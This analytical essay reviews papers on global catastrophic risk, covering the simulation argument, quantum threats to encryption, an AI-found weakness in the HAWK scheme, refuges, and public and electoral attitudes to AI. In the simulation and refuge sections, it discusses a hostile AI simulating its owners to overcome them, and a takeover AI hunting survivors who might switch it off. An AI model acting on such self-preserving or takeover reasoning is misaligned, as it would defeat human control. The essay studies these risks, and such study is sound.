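The argument does better on a weaker reading. Ćirković claims only that the likelihood that we live in a simulation goes down, not that it becomes tiny, and we don't know which of Bostrom's three possibilities is true. If someone starts out giving each a one-third chance, Ćirković might persuade them to raise the chance that mature civilizations abstain to one half. If they split the rest evenly, their confidence that they live in a simulation drops from 33 to 25 percent. Bostrom accepts this form of reasoning. For example, he writes that discovering a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilization would make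 it less likely that we are simulated. I think the argument can justify a modest change of mind if one finds its second and third steps convincing.

### An AI that has displaced its makers

Bostrom's first fraction is the share of civilizations that survive to maturity. If an AI wipes out the civilization that built it, that civilization doesn't count as surviving, but the AI is still there and may have the computers to run simulations.

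Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, give several reasons why an AI might want to run simulations. It could simulate its own origin to learn what other AIs are likely to exist elsewhere, which matters if it expects to compete or bargain with them. It could also use simulations to test new versions of itself or generate training data. An early, hostile AI could simulate its owners to work out how to overcome them. Turchin and colleagues guess that these purposes would each take anywhere from a few simulations to trillions. A forum post, *Our Reality*, applies the point about other AIs to a machine that wants only to make paperclips. The machine would have no interest in human history for its own sake, but simulating it could reveal what rivals to expect, and that knowledge would help it make more paperclips. It would be indifferent to any suffering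 in the simulation.

This is instrumental convergence applied to simulations, and it is the strongest objection here to Ćirković's argument. The argument depends on an AI catastrophe reducing the number of simulators, but a catastrophe may only replace one simulator with another. Turchin and colleagues also count alien civilizations, so even certain human extinction would not rule out someone simulating us. They suggest that if all benevolent AIs refused to simulate suffering people, the chance that we are simulated might fall only from 99.999 to 99.9 percent. Those percentages are illustrative, but even that small drop corresponds to removing 99 percent of all simulations.

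This reply has two weak points. First, an AI studying its rivals needs accurate predictions, which might not require simulating conscious people. Saad expects that most large social simulations will contain no conscious minds. Second, the AI's simulations might not resemble its makers' past. *Simulation argument errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bostrom's formula covers only ancestor-simulations and so gives a lower bound on the simulated share, which favours Turchin and colleagues. But Bostrom deliberately restricted the argument to ancestor-simulations, because it is less clear that the principle about belief applies across very different kinds of observers.

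Saad roughly estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible in our own future, there is about a 25 percent chance that nobody will run them at scale. That includes about 15 percent for AIs that take control and choose not to run them, and about 5 percent for a universal human ban. By these estimates, Ćirković's scenario is possible but less likely than not.

### Whether the probability should change spending

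If Ćirković is right that we are less likely to be living in a simulation, the case for moving money depends on what would be different if we were.

The main difference if we live in a simulation is that someone could switch it off. Bostrom and Ćirković had both listed this as an existential risk before 2015. Turchin and colleagues think most kinds of simulation would end within a few hundred years, probably because a simulated civilization that builds its own superintelligence takes too much computing power to run. In that case, preventing a nuclear war would still save the people alive now but would not secure a future of millions of years. Saad agrees that the possibility of a shutdown weakens the case for work aimed at the far future, whether or not anyone can reduce the risk.

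So a lower chance that we are simulated makes prevention only a little more valuable. In the earlier example, the chance that we are not simulated rises from 67 to 75 percent. If simulations always ended early, this would raise the expected long-run value of preventing a nuclear war by an eighth. It would raise the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, so their ranking would not change. Ćirković's abstract lists the misuse of biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes as the risks that deserve greater priority, but none of the steps is a reason to rank these above AI, and the first two assume that AI is dangerous. Any extra money would have to come from work on preventing a shutdown of the simulation, which has hardly any funding, or from spending unrelated to catastrophes.

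However, Turchin and colleagues think that many simulations would exist to study how civilizations destroy themselves, for example through a nuclear arms race, and would start from conditions that make disaster likely. If we become less confident that we live in one of these, we should be slightly less worried about nuclear war.

Bostrom himself advises that "to a first approximation" people should do the same things whether or not they are simulated. He makes a partial exception for creating superintelligence, where he thinks the possible existence of simulators could matter both ethically and prudentially. If he is right, the simulation argument bears more on how to build advanced AI than on how much to spend on protection against asteroids.

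### Quantum computers and encryption

Majot and Yampolskiy's paper, printed just before Ćirković's, is about a much more concrete danger, quantum computers. Baum and Tonn thought it might be the first to analyze them as a catastrophic threat. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can. Encryption based on two of those problems protects much of the world's communication. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve encryption relies on a related problem, the discrete logarithm.

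Majot and Yampolskiy, in *Global catastrophic risk and security implications of quantum computers*, describe two ways quantum computers could lead to catastrophe. In the first, governments read their citizens' private messages with relative ease, which leads to rights violations and atrocities. Majot and Yampolskiy describe the owners of such a machine as being in a "god-like position". In the second, someone forges digital certificates, the electronic documents that prove who a website or program comes from. A forger could pose as a bank, a stock exchange or a software company, and the loss of trust could bring down the world economy. Majot and Yampolskiy propose new encryption that quantum computers can't break, along with national and international regulation to contain the computers and promote their responsible use.

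The technical premise is sound, but both paths to catastrophe require much more than a quantum computer. Reading everyone's messages would help a police state, but the state would also need people willing to act on what it read. Forged certificates could cause enormous losses, but farms, factories and power stations would still be standing, and companies could replace the broken algorithms. I think a computer that broke current encryption could cause a severe economic crisis and aid repression. It would cause a global catastrophe only if the attack came suddenly, while most of the world still used the old encryption, and if something else stopped societies from recovering.

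New algorithms can't protect encrypted messages that have already been stored for surveillance. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, reports allegations that governments including China and Russia are already storing such messages to read once quantum computers can decrypt them. Forgery doesn't carry the same risk, since a certificate forged in ten years can't divert a payment made today. Just Security also describes Chinese researchers breaking RSA with a quantum computer, but the number they factored was only 50 bits long, compared with the standard 2,048.

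Later writers have looked beyond encryption. Lundblad (2021), in *Quantum computing*, adds optimization and simulation to the areas the technology is likely to affect. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, attributes the existential threat to quantum simulation, which means modelling physical systems, not simulating people.

### New algorithms, and a new way to break them

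The first half of Majot and Yampolskiy's remedy is well under way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardized quantum-resistant algorithms, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. In 2022 it called for additional signature schemes. An AI model later found a serious weakness in one candidate, HAWK, that experts had missed in two years of review.

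Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack on HAWK, whose security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether anyone could find one. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One of the AI agents working on the problem dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another made it work.

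The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 was only a weakened test version, and larger keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher's blog post, explains that HAWK's whole appeal was its efficiency. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

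Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't affect NIST's other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. Late failures also happened before AI took part. An earlier candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls this the perfect time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. The post is less reassuring about public-key cryptography's reliance on a handful of mathematical problems, which too few people have studied to be sure no better attacks exist. The HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

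The replacement algorithms in Majot and Yampolskiy's remedy therefore have to withstand AI as well as quantum computers. Regulating quantum computers would not have stopped the HAWK attack, which ran on ordinary computers. Anthropic shared its result with HAWK's designers in June, a month before publishing, and no user had to change anything. Anthropic does not say how researchers should respond if a model breaks a system that people already rely on, but it says that academia, government and industry will all have to help answer that question.

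## Surviving a catastrophe and motivating people to prevent one: where AI fits

New encryption and safer AI are ways to prevent a catastrophe. Two other papers in the issue are about whether refuges could keep a small group of people alive to rebuild civilization if prevention fails.

### Refuges and runaway AI

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) says the case for building a refuge depends on all three of these conditions. A global catastrophe has to happen, the people in the refuge have to survive it, and they then need some advantage that lets them help civilization recover when people outside could not.

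Beckstead sorts the catastrophes by whether people in a refuge would survive and be useful afterwards, and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. In an "overkill" scenario, the people in the refuge die too. His examples include self-replicating nanomachines that consume the planet, the shutdown of a simulation we live in, and runaway AI. In an "underkill" scenario, such as an earthquake or a hurricane, so many people survive outside that nobody needs the refuge. He also thinks refuges are of little use against very long-term damage to the environment, including climate change.

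Beckstead covers runaway AI and alien invasion together in only a sentence or two, writing that such hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". This is hard to fault, because a refuge works by outlasting a danger. Smoke from a nuclear war eventually clears, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect, but an AI that has taken over would still be there when the refuge ran out of food. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, the AI would also have a reason to look for survivors, who might one day try to switch it off. Beckstead doesn't discuss the third condition for AI, but it looks just as doubtful, because even people the AI never found could not rebuild civilization on a planet it controlled.

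Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are much more hopeful about refuges in general. Their ideal refuge, whether underground, underwater or in space, needs nothing from the Earth's surface. The people inside would need their own food supply. Making food chemically takes less energy than growing plants, though the food may be less pleasant to eat. An underground refuge would overheat unless it shed its waste heat, for example into groundwater or a glacier. A refuge in space would be very expensive, so Baum and colleagues suggest adding it to missions that will fly anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons.

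This doesn't contradict Beckstead directly, since he asks whether refuges are worth building and they ask how to build a good one. They write that refuges could help with "many" catastrophes, but neither their abstract nor their non-technical summary mentions AI. The enemies they consider are other survivors, and they recommend secrecy as a defence. A refuge hidden from desperate people might not be hidden from a superintelligence. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) lists refuges among the possible responses to natural disasters and unknown threats, but not to emerging technologies, the category that contains AI.

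Refuges are more useful when AI triggers another kind of catastrophe. Terrorists might use narrow AI to design a pandemic, as in one of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, or a faulty AI warning system might start a nuclear war. Survivors would then face disease or famine, but not a hostile intelligence searching for them.

Beckstead doubts that refuges would help much, even in an engineered pandemic. He can imagine people in a refuge being the sole survivors in only two cases, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation). The pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. After a famine or a social collapse, a refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills, though it might have the advantage of a well-organized group with both in one place. Beckstead guesses that ordinary work on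 biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food would still do more good.

Covid-19 has since provided some evidence about refuges during pandemics. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes a study in which Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams treat China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the pandemic's first two years. They conclude that a refuge may not have to be remote or exotic. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build refuges, but it also supports Beckstead's point that places nobody built as refuges already provide some of the same protection. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn and colleagues, 2026) reviews which existing places would best withstand nuclear war, asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions.

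Refuges also cost a lot for each life they save. Beckstead points out that they look cost-effective only if one counts all the future generations that a few survivors would make possible.

### Reasons to act that don't depend on the far future

Under the far future argument, people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of those who will live thousands to billions of years from now. Baum thinks the argument is sound, but he also thinks many people don't accept it. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25 percent a year, and lives saved 100 years later at 8 percent a year. At those rates, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 87 lives 20 years from now, or about 2,200 lives 100 years from now.

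Baum therefore looks for other motives. One is that many catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them helps people alive now. Another is co-benefits, the benefits an action has apart from reducing the risk of catastrophe. Insulating a building, for instance, cuts greenhouse gas emissions and also saves the owner money. Baum also discusses mainstreaming, which means building risk reduction into existing activities, such as including storm surge protection in a town's ordinary planning. Baum concludes that these motives are enough to reduce "probably a large majority" of the total risk.

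Baum reaches this conclusion by going through eight categories of threat without quantifying any of them. The claim therefore depends on how much of the total risk each category contains. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent for nuclear war. On these figures, AI makes up about three-quarters of the risk from the three sources, and still more than half if one counts any full-scale nuclear war, which Ord puts at 5 percent. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, Baum's claim can't hold in general unless it holds for AI.

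Baum classes the danger from AI as near-future only, but his near future lasts several millennia, so it would include an AI catastrophe in the year 2900. In the expert assessments he cites, dangerous AI had a significant probability of arriving within this century or the next. He acknowledges that people often care little about events even several decades away. In 2015, timing was therefore a weak motive for prevention, but it is a stronger one now that AI is speeding up the work of the companies that build it.

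He proposes that an AI designed to be "friendly" to humanity could also help with other problems, a co-benefit that could appeal to people who have no fear of AI. But most of these benefits come from the system's abilities, so a company can spend little on safety and still sell a capable product, as long as nothing goes badly wrong. Shulman and Thornley explain that competition makes this worse, because rivals may cut corners and the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. The promise of useful AI therefore gives people a stronger motive to build AI than to make it safe. The two motives coincide only where customers pay for safety itself, for example because they want a system that reliably does what they ask.

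For mainstreaming, Baum suggests general technology regulation. Regulators often find it efficient to write rules for several technologies together, so concern about other technologies could produce a framework that also covers AI.

Relinquishment means not developing a dangerous technology at all. Baum calls this a large sacrifice, because AI could solve many social problems, and thinks that sometimes only the far-future benefits could justify it. The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI would require much less, a delay of weeks or months.

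### What prevention is worth to people alive today

Shulman and Thornley supply the numbers that Baum's argument lacked. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and calculate what the United States should pay to make one less likely:

1. They propose a package of measures on pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
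2. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, this saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million or more when it assesses safety rules, which makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the test even if benefits to future generations are ignored, which is the result Baum's claim requires.

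The weakest step is the assumed 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as plausible. With their other assumptions unchanged, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error, though they think 0.5 points is a better estimate and several of their other assumptions are deliberately cautious. The case for the AI part alone is much stronger. They expect work on AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion, and at the same values that spending breaks even if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

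Shulman and Thornley think, as Baum does, that slowing down risky technologies could place extreme burdens on people today, but their own method gives a less clear answer for AI. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10 percent comes to about 1 percent per decade, which gives each person a roughly 0.6 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. At $7 million per death, removing that risk would be worth about $41,000 to each American over ten years, before discounting. That is a lot to weigh against the benefits of AI, although other countries would have to give it up too. For someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller, the figure is about $400, and giving up AI looks like a bad deal. Whether the case for giving up AI needs the far future argument therefore depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

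Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that showing prevention is worth the money doesn't give anyone a motive to campaign for it. A safer world benefits many people, but a campaigner bears a large part of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit. They expect people who care about the far future to do much of the campaigning. This qualifies Baum's claim, because the people who persuade governments may need the far future argument to start campaigning, even if governments don't need it to justify most prevention. The case for refuges depends on that argument more directly, since refuges would save only a small share of the people alive today. Even so, if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

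### How many people fear extinction, and from what

Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 adults in four Western countries in January and February 2013. Twenty-four percent of respondents put the chance of humans being wiped out within 100 years at 50 percent or more, and 39 percent put it at 30 percent or more. Fifty-four percent saw at least a 50 percent chance that "our existing way of life" would end in that time.

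These results can't show fear of AI, because neither question named a cause. The questionnaire also covered 23 specific worries, from climate change to online bullying, but AI wasn't among them. The closest item was "technological changes (e.g. internet, social networking)". Randle and Eckersley think the answers probably express a general unease about the future rather than a judgment about particular risks.

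Baum and Tonn think the survey suggests that efforts to confront the threats could win significant public support, since 78 percent of respondents agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life". But people who thought extinction likely were no more likely to agree than the rest (77 percent against 78). They were more likely to say we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love (60 percent against 44), and twice as likely to believe in a final conflict between good and evil (58 percent against 29). The survey can't establish that fear causes these attitudes, but it gives little reason to expect that frightening people would make them support prevention.

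A more recent survey did ask about causes. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimate that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 25 percent asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9 percent AI.

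In a 2023 YouGov poll that gave people a list of possible causes, about 17 percent chose AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find the danger plausible only once someone mentions it, or feel silly raising it themselves. Neither figure measures how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, and both predate the AI advances of the past two years. Still, if fewer than one person in ten thinks of AI unprompted, Baum has a good reason to look for motives other than fear of extinction.

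### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The US elections of November 2026 showed how strong those other motives can be. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the AI issues on which candidates of both parties campaigned. In August, Turner Lee and West (2026) examined the backlash against AI data centers in *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Garekar (2026) reported in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that the Pennsylvania Democrat Paige Cognetti compared the industry to earlier companies that "left us with their mess to clean up".

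Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for federal office or state governor in which Democratic advertising called for holding technology companies to account. By the same count, only two Democratic ads mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns on this issue, and its total includes ads with little connection to AI, such as one in Nevada that linked the governor to billionaire donors like Elon Musk. The most common themes were the cost of living and political corruption, though some ads warned of AI's dangers and others were about protecting children.

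Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The campaigns support half of Baum's argument, since many people will act on AI for reasons unrelated to the far future, or even to catastrophe. But a co-benefit requires a single action that both addresses people's other concerns and reduces catastrophic risk, and most of these demands would do only the first. Making data centres pay for their own power would lower household bills without making any AI system safer, and age limits on chatbots would protect children without making an AI takeover less likely.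 The pauses on data centres that some candidates wanted come closer to doing both, because AI research needs computing power, but a pause in one state may only move construction to another. Gioino (2026), in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, describes the winners' task as bringing bills down without stalling investment in AI. If they manage that, the effect on catastrophic risk will probably be small.

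Mainstreaming looks more promising. A law on children's chatbots could require companies to test their models before release and admit outside auditors, and Congress could later extend those requirements to models that might help build weapons or escape human control. In Transformer's view, the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. But somebody has to ask for rules on catastrophic risk, and voters angry about electricity prices have no particular reason to do so.
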